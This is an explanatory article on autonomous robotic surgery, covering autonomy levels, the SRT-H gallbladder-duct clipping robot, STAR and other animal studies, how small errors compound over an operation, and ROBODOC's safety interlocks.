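# Robotic surgery without human surgeons: the safety case, failure handling and remote human oversight

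## What surgery without a surgeon would mean

In a surgical robot, a computer controls the motors that hold, guide or move a surgical instrument. The first robotic operation was a brain biopsy in 1985, and such machines are now ordinary hospital equipment. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the robotic share of general surgery from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. In nearly all of these operations, a surgeon sits at a console and the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements. In autonomous surgery, the machine does some or all of the surgeon's work.

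No approved system performs a complete operation on a person without a surgeon, though several perform part of one. Whether those parts could be combined into a complete operation depends on what an operation involves, and much of that is not surgery in the narrow sense.

### The jobs in one operation

Keyhole removal of the gallbladder (laparoscopic cholecystectomy) is a convenient example. German surgeons performed 161,734 of these operations in 2018, and the steps are standard enough that researchers often use the procedure as a benchmark, according to *Surgeon posture evaluation during simulated laparoscopic and robotic-assisted cholecystectomy*.

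The patient arrives with an empty stomach. A nurse checks identity and allergies, the surgeon confirms that the operation is still the right one, and the anaesthetist examines the airway and chooses the drugs. In the operating room, the anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep, relaxes the muscles and passes a breathing tube into the windpipe. From then on, monitors show the heart trace, the blood pressure, the oxygen in the blood and the carbon dioxide in the breath.

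The surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas and pushes four narrow tubes, called ports, through its wall. In the technique that *Comparative Analysis of Immunological Profiles in Women* describes, one port carries the camera, one carries a grasper that pulls the gallbladder up out of the way, and two carry the working instruments. The dangerous part of the operation is in Calot's triangle, a small patch of tissue containing the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that feeds it. The triangle is close to the main bile duct, which the surgeon must not cut. The surgeon clears the triangle, identifies the gallbladder's duct and artery, clips and cuts them, peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out. Lists of the steps differ, even for an operation this standard. *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* includes an X-ray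 of the bile ducts as one of four main steps, but the German description doesn't include one.

Afterwards the anaesthetist wakes the patient, removes the breathing tube and hands over to the recovery room, where nurses watch patients as the drugs wear off. In Britain, the Association of Anaesthetists' *Immediate post anaesthesia recovery 2013*, now under review, requires one trained person to watch each patient until the patient controls their own airway, has stable breathing and circulation, and is awake enough to communicate. At least two staff must be present while any patient is not yet fit to go to the ward. ANZCA's *PS04 Statement on the post anaesthesia care unit* sets a similar one-to-one rule for Australia and New Zealand.

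| Stage | Job | Who does it today | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Check identity, allergies, fasting | Nurse | Watching |
| Arrival | Confirm the operation, obtain consent | Surgeon | Judgement |
| Arrival | Assess airway, heart and lungs; choose drugs | Anaesthetist | Judgement |
| Before the first cut | Give the drugs, place the breathing tube | Anaesthetist | Hands, judgement |
| Before the first cut | Position the patient, lay out instruments | Nurses | Hands |
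| Operation | Place ports, hold tissue out of the way | Surgeon, with an assistant | Hands |
| Operation | Identify duct and artery; decide whether to go on | Surgeon | Judgement |
| Operation | Clip, cut, control bleeding, remove the gallbladder | Surgeon | Hands |
| Throughout | Keep the patient asleep and stable | Anaesthetist | Watching, judgement |
| Throughout | Pass, fetch and count instruments | Scrub nurse, circulating nurse | Hands, watching |
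| Waking | Reverse the muscle relaxant, remove the tube | Anaesthetist | Judgement, hands |
| Recovery | Watch breathing, pain and signs of bleeding | Recovery nurse | Watching, hands |
| Recovery | Decide that the patient can leave | Recovery nurse, anaesthetist | Judgement |

The surgeon does four of these thirteen jobs. A robot that did all four perfectly would still need an anaesthetist, whose work overlaps very little with the surgeon's. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* lists about 20 small steps for each profession in a spinal procedure where doctors inject cement into a vertebra. Surgeons and nurses had 18 steps in common, while anaesthetists had only five in common with either.

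The table omits the surgeon's job of approving what the team does, because nobody sees it happen. In *Acoustic Biotopes, Listeners and Sound-Induced Action*, a study of hip replacements, the team does nothing without the surgeon's approval. Without a surgeon, someone or something else would have to give that approval.

### Six levels of autonomy

Engineers use a scale borrowed from driverless cars to describe how much a robot does by itself. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the scale as follows. The examples for levels 1 to 3 are machines in that review.

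- Level 0, no autonomy. The surgeon works without a robot, as in the keyhole operation above.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The surgeon controls every movement continuously, and the robot filters tremor or limits where the instrument can go. The da Vinci system is the familiar example.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The surgeon supplies the plan and the robot carries out a preprogrammed task. The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a water jet, inside boundaries that the surgeon has drawn.
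- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot proposes a plan from the patient's scans, the surgeon accepts or changes it, and the robot carries it out. TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip replacements this way while the surgeon watches.
- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot picks the best plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish even if the surgeon never steps in. A machine that planned and completed a gallbladder removal after one signature would qualify. Lee and colleagues found none.
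- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot needs no approval and deals with every complication itself. No surgical robot does this. The nearest thing in daily use is the heart pacemaker, which Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

Lee and colleagues screened almost 38,000 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. One of the level 3 robots mills bone, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, came with any data from clinical testing.

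These percentages are less reliable than they look, because reviewers assign the same machine to different levels. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale and repeats Lee's totals, but describes AquaBeam as level 3. Gumbs and colleagues put bone milling at level 4, one level higher than Lee does, and add laser eye surgery at level 4.

The trouble arises because one number covers several functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the technical standard behind the scale separates four: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Lee and colleagues give most weight to who generates and selects the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a machine or a human hand removes the tissue. One reader can therefore learn that level 4 is already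 routine and another that no level 4 device exists, though both may have the same bone-milling robot in mind. The four functions are more useful than the single number for judging safety.

### Absent, hands-off, not responsible

"Without a surgeon" can mean three different arrangements, and press reports run them together.

In the first, no surgeon is in the room. A distant surgeon moves the instruments over a network, which is called telesurgery. On 21 March 2026, surgical teams in China and Brazil completed three operations between the two countries, one of them across about 18,000 kilometres, according to MicroPort's *Toumai® Surgical Robotic System Supports Intercontinental Procedure* (2026). Telesurgery can be level 1 from start to finish.

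In the second, no surgeon controls the instruments. The bone-milling robots work like this, with the surgeon a few steps away and able to stop the machine.

No cleared robot operates under the third arrangement, in which no surgeon is responsible. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", and Lee and colleagues note that under its definition the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. Responsibility at higher levels of autonomy is unsettled. Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon would be responsible for a robot's error, while Gumbs and colleagues want all three to share responsibility. The autonomy scale does not determine who is responsible, since a surgeon may supervise at any level.

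A case from July 2026 shows how easily these arrangements are confused. Surgeons at the University of California San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two large animals. The university's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that they controlled the robots throughout and that, in one operation, a human surgeon worked beside the robot as its assistant. The New York Sun ran the story under the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) and explained in the line below that skilled surgeons had controlled the robots remotely.

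### Reports of robots operating alone

Some web pages describe fully autonomous operations on people. As of early December 2026, none of these accounts leads back to a hospital, trial or paper that documents a whole operation with no surgeon involved. Where an account does have a source, the source describes something narrower.

In August 2025 the company Monogram Technologies announced the first "fully autonomous" knee replacement with a robotic saw on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad. MedTech Dive reported that it was part of a trial of 102 operations. But surgeons from the United States had flown in to perform it, according to BioSpectrum India's *Shalby Multi-Specialty Hospitals performs world's first fully autonomous robotic joint replacement surgery* (2025), so "fully autonomous" probably describes only the robot's part of the work.

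That December, a robot from the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot operated on the bile duct of a 30-kilogram pig, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. tech360.tv reported that the robot completed 88% of the surgical steps. In Hong Kong, CUHK researchers had a robot hold back tissue, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel in a live animal, each as a separate task. A robot that clips and cuts gallbladder ducts by itself has so far worked only on tissue outside a living body.

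In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 studies of robots that learn by trial and error or from examples. They found no case in which a robot trained by trial and error had operated autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests that matched regulators' requirements. Gerosideris (2026) wrote in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*, a Greek HuffPost article, that autonomous surgery was still experimental on 1 December 2026.

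### Whether full autonomy is the right aim

The usual argument for surgical autonomy starts with the shortage of surgeons. Training takes many years, and patients wait for surgery or go without. Michael Yip, an engineer on the San Diego project, argues that remotely operated and autonomous robots could bring critical surgery to people who otherwise would not get it.

The point is clearer in emergencies far from a large hospital. More than 690,000 people in the United States have a stroke from a blocked artery each year. Doctors can pull out the clot with a catheter, a thin tube steered through the blood vessels, but mostly at large centres, so rural patients lose time travelling. Yang and colleagues suggest placing partly autonomous catheter robots in local hospitals under a remote specialist. They also argue that robots could make results more consistent. In one catheter repair of the heart's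 mitral valve, operators' success rates reach a turning point after about 50 cases and are still improving at 200. A robot with some of that skill could help doctors who will never see so many cases.

Elon Musk predicted on the podcast Moonshots in January 2026 that in "three years" Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. He added that by then there would probably be more such robots than surgeons on Earth. Fortune gave the date as 2030. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the claim "not credible" in The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*. Caplan said that human bodies vary too much for accurate programming, that some surgery borders on art, and that it would take years to compare outcomes and show that robots are as good.

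The first of those reasons has weakened, because newer robots learn from examples, while older ones followed written rules. The last still holds, because however skilled a robot becomes, somebody has to operate on many patients with it and wait to see how they fare. Tesla's changing schedule for Optimus also gives some reason for doubt. In 2022 Musk suggested that production models could be available the next year, and in 2024 he moved the target for sales to 2026.

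Other researchers think the goal itself is wrong. Yang and colleagues see "minimal need to completely automate a procedure" and would automate the hardest subtasks first. They divide clot removal into four parts. The first, getting into the blood vessel, is easy enough for local staff with modest training. The next two, steering up to the aortic arch and from there into the brain, are hard and should go to the robot. The last, taking out the clot, is moderately hard and could go to the robot or to local staff under an expert's guidance. Shahid and colleagues likewise would match the level of autonomy to the job, and reject the idea that autonomy should increase until it replaces the surgeon.

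This seems the better plan wherever a competent person is already at the bedside. It helps less where there is no such person, which is the situation the argument from scarcity is about. It also suits some operations better than others. In a gallbladder removal, the hardest subtask is telling the ducts apart. A robot that did only this would leave a person to place the ports and stop any bleeding, and that person would have to be a surgeon or close to one.

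### Five terms for arguing about safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, it might claim that a robot can safely remove gallbladders from a particular group of patients at a particular hospital, with specified staff on call. Evidence could support or refute that claim, whereas "the robot is safe" is too vague to test.

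A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. If the robot has mistaken the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct, that is a hazard even before it cuts anything. Somebody can still catch the mistake in the time between the hazard and the harm.

The operating envelope is the set of patients, anatomy, equipment and conditions for which a system has been shown to work. For a gallbladder robot, it might cover planned operations on adults who have had no earlier surgery near the gallbladder. A badly inflamed gallbladder could fall outside it, and the team may discover the inflammation only after inserting the camera.

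A safe state is one the system can enter after a fault and remain in without the patient getting worse. Early in a gallbladder removal, the robot can hold still as long as someone keeps the anaesthetic going, but this is no longer safe once an artery is bleeding.

The fallback is the machine or people that take over when the automated system cannot continue. Khanna and colleagues want protocols for a surgical team to step in and finish the operation by open or manual surgery, a switch surgeons call conversion. A level 4 robot may still signal for such help, but under Lee's definition a level 5 robot must handle every emergency without a surgeon, so its fallback would have to be another machine.

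## A robot that clips and cuts gallbladder ducts by itself

In July 2025, engineers and surgeons from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical published a test of a robot that clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery with nobody at the controls. The software, SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), drives a research version of the da Vinci robot. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training, and it finished the clipping and cutting on all eight.

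The team calls the result "step-level autonomy", which is fair. The robot did about half of one of the thirteen jobs in a gallbladder removal. It placed the clips and made the cuts, which can't be undone, but it did not control bleeding or take the gallbladder out.

### Seventeen tasks

The aim of this step is to close each tube with clips and then cut it, so that neither end leaks. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the training data, breaks the step into 17 tasks.

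The left arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls, which separates the two tubes. The right arm puts a clip at the bottom of the left-hand tube, usually the duct, and returns to its starting position for a new clip. It puts the second clip close to the first and the third near the top, then cuts between the second and third with scissors, leaving two clips on the part that would stay in a patient. The arm returns to its starting position after each clip and cut, so each tube takes eight tasks. The robot then repeats them on the right-hand tube, usually the artery, for a total of one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns.

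*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on evaluating surgical robot software in simulation, defines success for the same tasks. For the first clip, the jaws must surround the duct, close, open again and leave the clip in place. The arm must then withdraw while the other arm loosens its pull. A trial fails if any part is wrong. The criteria cover where the clip and instruments end up, but not whether the closed duct would leak.

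### Two policies and a correction flag

In robotics, a policy is a program that turns sensor readings into actions. SRT-H has two policies, and they communicate in plain English.

Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the abdomen, and outputs a task instruction (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction (such as "move the right gripper away from me") and a true-or-false correction flag. If the flag is true, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction. Otherwise, it receives the task instruction.

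The low-level policy combines that one instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments. It then generates about two seconds of arm movement, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a technical summary of the work.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) has videos of the robot correcting its mistakes. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once. The high-level policy switches to a correction, the low-level policy moves the applier, and the robot clips only one tube. In others, the applier overshoots the tube or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again.

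Because the instructions are in words, a person can read each one as it appears and overrule it by speaking. But an instruction shows only what the robot is about to attempt, and it can be wrong. In the team's tests, the high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right corrective movement from 18 kinds only 70% of the time.

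An accuracy of 70% sounds worryingly low for a surgical robot, but it did less damage than one might expect because the policy issues a new instruction every three seconds, so a good instruction can follow a bad one. If each choice were independent, three wrong choices in a row would happen less than 3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an image that leads to one wrong choice is likely to lead to another three seconds later. The same policy also produces the flag and chooses the task, so one misleading image could make both wrong, which is a reason to want a separate run-time monitor.

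### Learning from staged mistakes

Both policies learned by copying people. The published dataset holds more than 18,000 short demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, from 34 pig gallbladders. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports a training set of roughly 16,000 demonstrations and 17 hours, so the dataset probably includes some recordings the team didn't train on.

Two research assistants, not surgeons, operated the robot for the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them. To get many demonstrations from each piece of tissue, they used clips with the latch disabled and stopped the scissors before the blades met. They clipped and cut for real only in the last repetition. Because each gallbladder has two tubes to cut, the 18,000 demonstrations can contain at most 68 real cuts. For the rest, Hansen and colleagues edited the recorded movement so that the scissors appeared to close.

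Demonstrations that start with an error may be the most useful, because a policy trained only on good performances has no example to copy once an instrument drifts out of place. The research assistants therefore made errors on purpose, such as missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, and recorded how they corrected them. They kept these recoveries in separate folders, which made labelling simple. The correction flag was true for everything in a recovery folder and false for everything else.

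All the staged errors involved position, such as a gripper too far left or a clip applier too deep. Tissue from a dead animal cannot bleed, so the robot's training included no demonstrations of anyone dealing with a bleeding artery.

### The test on eight gallbladders

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight gallbladders without human correction. ZME Science reported that the robot corrected itself six times per procedure on average, or about 48 times in total. It recovered from every error it made, though the same report describes the tasks as completed "without error".

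In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot was nearly 41% slower, but its movements were shorter and smoother. The team modified the instruments not to clip or cut, so that the robot and the surgeon could perform the motions on the same tissue. The comparison therefore does not show whose clips would hold better.

The researchers also made the task harder by changing the robot's starting position and adding a dye that looked like blood, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. The robot handled both changes, even though its training data contained no dyed tissue. Real bleeding would be harder to handle, because blood from a cut artery keeps covering the view and the surgeon has little time to find the source.

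The team ran ablations, which are tests with one part of the design removed or replaced, to see which parts mattered. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no cameras on the instruments, and a third skipped the extra training in which people correct the high-level policy while it runs. The fourth replaced the two policies with a single policy that went straight from images to movement. The team compared the versions on success, speed and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering.

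A hospital could not simply load the SRT-H software onto the da Vinci it already owns. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* credits SRT-H with needing no special fixtures, but Hansen and colleagues describe cameras mounted on the instruments, a custom rack under the tissue and a custom frame in place of the abdominal wall. The instrument cameras matter because keyhole surgery often allows only the single view from the endoscope, as Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*.

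### What people did for the robot

In the set-up that Hansen and colleagues describe, people did the hardest part before the robot started, using forceps to clear Calot's triangle until the duct and artery were plainly visible. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety and use it to avoid cutting the wrong duct. The team also rejected about 10% of the gallbladders for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The eight test gallbladders were presumably prepared the same way.

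During preparation, the team clamped the open end of the gallbladder's duct to keep bile from running out. In a patient that duct has no open end, because it joins the main bile duct. The main bile duct was apparently no longer attached, so the robot had no chance to cut it by mistake.

A third robot arm held the gallbladder nearly upright throughout, and the camera stayed still. The robot stopped whenever it needed a new clip or a different tool, and a person supplied it, as a scrub nurse would. The tissue wasn't inflamed and didn't move with breathing. The experiment didn't involve placing ports, peeling the gallbladder off the liver or keeping an animal alive under anaesthetic.

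Axel Krieger, a Johns Hopkins engineer who helped develop SRT-H, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could always stop it and finish by hand. None of the eight runs needed a surgeon, so the test doesn't show one taking over partway through.

Krieger's laboratory has since begun to test abnormal anatomy. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested only the cutting task, using a model gallbladder, normal pig gallbladders, and pig gallbladders whose duct and artery were swapped or not fully cleared. They compared policies trained only on 700 demonstrations on the model with policies also trained on 700 videos of real tissue. The videos had no record of how the instruments moved, so software estimated the movements from the images, with an average error of 9.5 millimetres for the scissors. Despite these errors, adding the videos substantially improved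 performance on real tissue for all three kinds of policy tested.

That is encouraging, because surgical video is plentiful and robot recordings are scarce. It also shows how closely the conditions a learned policy can handle depend on its training data. Nobody has yet shown that SRT-H can recognise an unusual gallbladder and slow down, as a surgeon who has seen a hundred normal ones usually can.

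### How small errors add up

A long operation is harder to automate than a short one, even if none of its tasks is hard. Suppose that each of the 17 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, that the tasks are independent, and that one failure ruins the operation. The chance that all 17 succeed is 0.99^17, or about 84%, so about one operation in six would fail. To succeed in 99% of operations, the robot would need to succeed at each task 99.94% of the time.

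Success rates multiply in the same way in experiments. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), a two-armed robot that had reached a surgical needle picked it up 90% of the time. After a successful pick-up, it changed its grip correctly 66.7% of the time. It completed the whole sequence in 60% of trials, which is 90% of 66.7%.

A failed attempt doesn't have to end the operation if the robot can recover from it. If a task succeeds on the first try with probability *p*, and the robot repairs a fraction *r* of failures, the task's overall probability of success is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. The table gives the chance of completing all 17 tasks.

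| First-try success per task | No recovery | Robot repairs half its failures | Robot repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 42% | 84% |
| 95% | 42% | 65% | 92% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% | 98% |

A robot that gets 90% of tasks right on the first try and repairs nine in ten failures completes as many tasks as one that gets 99% right on the first try and repairs none. Raising first-try success from 90% to 99% is very hard with living tissue, so the SRT-H team's focus on recovery makes sense.

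The team's figures suggest that the robot owed much of its success to recovering from errors. Its task instructions were 97% accurate. If it had also had a 97% chance of completing each task, it would have finished about 60% of operations, and its chance of completing eight in a row would have been less than 2%. It completed all eight, but eight successes are too few to rule out a failure rate that no hospital would accept.

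If an operation needs six corrections and all of them have to work, each correction must succeed about 99.8% of the time for the robot to finish 99% of operations. That allows roughly one failure in 600 corrections, and the test included only about 48. Some of those 48 were probably small adjustments that the robot could have done without, so the required success rate is probably somewhat lower.

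The calculation also assumes that every error can be repaired. The robot can retry a missed grasp in a few seconds, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong tube. If each of the two cuts is right 99% of the time and everything else is perfect, about 2% of operations still go wrong. An extra check just before each cut would therefore probably add more safety than the same check anywhere else in the sequence.

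The weakest assumption is that tasks fail independently. A difficult gallbladder makes every task difficult, so failures will tend to cluster in certain patients. The average success rate can then be higher than multiplying the success rates of the tasks predicts, while patients with the worst anatomy do much worse than average.

### STAR, an earlier robot in living pigs

Krieger and others at Johns Hopkins had already used an autonomous robot to operate on living animals. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together two cut ends of bowel, a procedure called an anastomosis. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) places STAR at level 3 on the autonomy scale.

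Engineers wrote STAR's rules for planning and movement instead of having it learn to sew from demonstrations, and they trained a neural network to detect when the tissue was still between breaths. One arm held a motorised suturing tool and the other held a special camera. In the live operations, a surgeon first cut the bowel, hung the two ends from the abdominal wall with threads and put fluorescent markers at the corners.

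STAR then waited for a pause in the breathing and built a three-dimensional map of the bowel. It generated two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, and an operator chose between them. For each stitch, the robot moved in, drove the needle, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight. It then took another picture, and if the tissue had moved more than 3 millimetres, it prompted the operator to approve a new plan.

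A person can inspect STAR's whole plan before the needle moves, which isn't possible with SRT-H. But STAR depends on markers and a custom camera, and it needs a rule for anything the tissue might do.

Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with four surgeons on synthetic bowel, which a platform moved to imitate breathing. The surgeons worked both by hand and with a da Vinci robot.

| Measure | STAR | Keyhole surgery by hand | Da Vinci |
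|---|---|---|---|
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average minutes to finish | 55 | 51 | 32 |

STAR was more consistent and needed fewer corrections, but it took much longer than a surgeon using a da Vinci. The comparison of stitch spacing is somewhat biased towards STAR, because it had a built-in target of 3 millimetres, while the surgeons were told only to sew as they would in a patient. The surgeons put their stitches closer together.

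A human operator made the corrections in STAR's column, stepping in 20 times over 118 stitches. The robot therefore placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt.

In four living pigs that figure fell to 66%. The operator adjusted 29 of 86 stitches by hand, about seven per animal. The pigs differed in size, the bowel swelled until it no longer fitted the tool's jaw, gas leaked out around the instruments, and the tool bent under load. The team also added human checks for the live operations, and a person had to approve each firing of the needle. STAR had no sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel were in its jaw.

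The pigs STAR operated on still survived the planned week, and their bowels healed much like that of the one pig a surgeon operated on by hand. The surgeon also had to reposition the needle, for 9 of 21 stitches, slightly more often than the robot did. But the surgeon took 25.6 minutes, while STAR averaged 62. One comparison animal is too few to decide whether the robot or the surgeon did better.

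The main advance from STAR to SRT-H is that the robot now makes its own corrections. STAR needed about seven per pig, made by a person, and SRT-H needed about six per gallbladder. SRT-H has not yet been tested in live animals, where it may also do worse, since STAR's first-try success rate fell by 17 percentage points between bench tests and live animals.

### Living animals in 2026

Three papers from 2026 describe robots that did some surgical work by themselves in living animals.

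The best success rate comes from eye surgery. Bian and colleagues built ARISE, a robot that injects under the retina or into its veins, and published the results in *Science Robotics*. The robot succeeded in all 60 attempts on pig eyes outside the body and all 48 in living animals, 16 for each of three kinds of injection. Its positioning errors were about 80% smaller than those of people working by hand and 55% smaller than those of people steering a robot. The tests reported in Xinhua's *Chinese researchers develop eye surgery robot* (2026) were on animals, although the article describes the system as able to work inside the human eye.

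The eye robot has an easier problem than SRT-H in one respect. An injection has one target and is over quickly, so errors have little time to build up. The hard part is extreme precision, and machines have long been more precise than human hands. ARISE is good evidence that a robot can do a short, exact task in living tissue, but it gives little guidance about a sequence of 17 tasks.

Mazza and colleagues in Dresden automated the job of the surgical assistant. A surgeon points at a piece of bowel with one instrument, and the robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to take the other end, pulls it straight and holds it there. The robot learned this from 120 demonstrations, using only the endoscope's view. It completed 17 of 20 attempts on a model abdomen and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body, without extra training on real tissue. Two general-purpose robot models, which had learned from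 much larger collections of everyday tasks, failed all 20 attempts on the model abdomen even after training on the same demonstrations. The team also describes some preliminary runs in living pigs but gives no success rate for them.

A robot assistant of this kind is easier to make safe than a robot surgeon, because the surgeon is already watching the tissue and can carry on if the robot lets go. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar role during complications, when a robot could take over simple work such as suction and leave the surgeon free to think.

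The closest thing to an operation took place in Seoul, where Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, had a learned policy remove the appendix from living rabbits with two robot arms and an electric cutting instrument. The policy completed three of four operations, going from the first grasp to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit stopped it before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

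The stop in the fourth rabbit is a small example of a fallback that worked. The robot halted while the rabbit was in a safe state, and a surgeon was standing by who could finish the work in the ordinary way. A halt in the middle of the cut would have been a harder test. The team also allowed electric current only under five conditions, including that the cutting jaw was closed, the policy had commanded current twice in a row, and an operator was holding the system enabled.

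In every rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments and then pressed a key to indicate the policy's current phase (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting). The team had built a program to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, an earlier version of that program had reduced the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%, because the policy performs the wrong action when it is given the wrong phase.

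SRT-H's high-level policy recognises the phase of the operation with 97% accuracy on prepared tissue under a fixed camera. In Seoul, phase recognition broke down when the camera and the tissue changed, while control of the arms held up well. If the same is true of SRT-H, working out when to place a clip will be harder in a living patient than placing it.

Yee and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring such policies can mislead. Engineers often judge a policy by how closely its predicted movements match a surgeon's recorded ones. This score improved steadily as the team retrained more of the network that processes the pictures. But the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its port rose from 6% to 69%, so a safety case based on the score would have favoured the most dangerous version.

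Yee and colleagues also tried training the policy first on 533 demonstrations from dead rabbits. This helped when they used only a quarter of the recordings from living rabbits, but it made almost no difference once they used half or more. They concluded that a policy for living tissue has to learn from living tissue. All of SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations come from dead tissue, so a version for patients would probably need new demonstrations recorded during real operations. Yee's team recorded theirs with small sensors clipped to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, and 135 minutes of recordings from four rabbits were enough.

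## Robots that already cut patients to a fixed plan

ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone for artificial joints, has been cutting patients' bones since 1992 without a human hand on the cutter. Unlike SRT-H, which learns from demonstrations, it removes exactly the bone that a surgeon specified beforehand.

IBM and the University of California, Davis, developed the first version of ROBODOC, which operated on dogs in 1990, according to *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016). The manufacturer has changed owners and names several times. Since 2014 it has been called THINK Surgical, and the robot has been called TSolution One.

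### From scan to cut

An artificial joint has to fit the bone closely and sit at the right angle. In a conventional hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the thigh bone with hand tools. In a knee replacement, the surgeon saws the ends of the thigh and shin bones along metal guides. ROBODOC instead shapes the bone with a spinning cutter on a robot arm.

*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the knee operation at Singapore General Hospital. It starts with a CT scan of the leg in slices less than 3 millimetres thick. The surgeon then chooses an implant and moves it around on a computer model made from the scan until the leg would be straight. This takes 15 to 20 minutes, and the finished plan determines every cut.

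In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee by hand and puts one pin through the thigh bone and another through the shin bone. Both pins attach to a frame on the robot, so the bones and the robot can't move relative to each other.

The robot must now match the plan drawn on a scan to the real bone in front of it, a step engineers call registration. For a rigid object such as a bone, this means finding one rotation *R* and one shift *p*. A point at position *a* on the scan is at position *b* = *Ra* + *p* in the operating room, and three matching points are enough to calculate *R* and *p*.

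ROBODOC originally used three metal pins that a surgeon had screwed into the bone before the scan. In the later method, instead of using pins, the surgeon touches many points on the bone with a probe, and software looks for the position in which they best fit the surface on the scan. Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues (2008) explain in *Surgical and Interventional Robotics* that the usual algorithm starts from a guess, pairs each touched point with the nearest point on the surface, computes a better position and repeats. A poor first guess can lead it to the wrong answer. Even a close fit at the touched points doesn't prove that the rest of the bone is in the right place, so engineers test registration on features that the software did not use.

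The surgeon then starts the robot, which mills both bones while running water cools them and washes away debris. During milling, the surgeon can pause, stop or recalibrate the robot but cannot steer it, according to ECRI's *Product Review* (2014). Afterward, the surgeon balances the ligaments, tries out the implant, cements it in place and closes the knee.

The team in Singapore consisted of a surgeon, an assistant, a scrub nurse and a manufacturer's employee who ran the robot and resolved its errors.

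### What makes the robot stop

A surgeon who used ROBODOC required that the robot never move out of control, never push too hard and never cut outside the planned region, and that the surgeon always be in charge. Jung lists the features that engineers built to meet these requirements.

Each joint has two position sensors, and the software can turn off the arm if they disagree. A force sensor measures how hard the cutter is pushing. At 1.5 kilograms of force the robot stops moving and turns off the cutter, and at 3 kilograms it cuts the power to both. The software also checks that the cutter's tip stays inside a safety volume, with a margin of 3 millimetres. It calculates this volume from the implant's shape rather than from the cutting-path file, so an error in that file would not corrupt the check. The safety system has its own processor.

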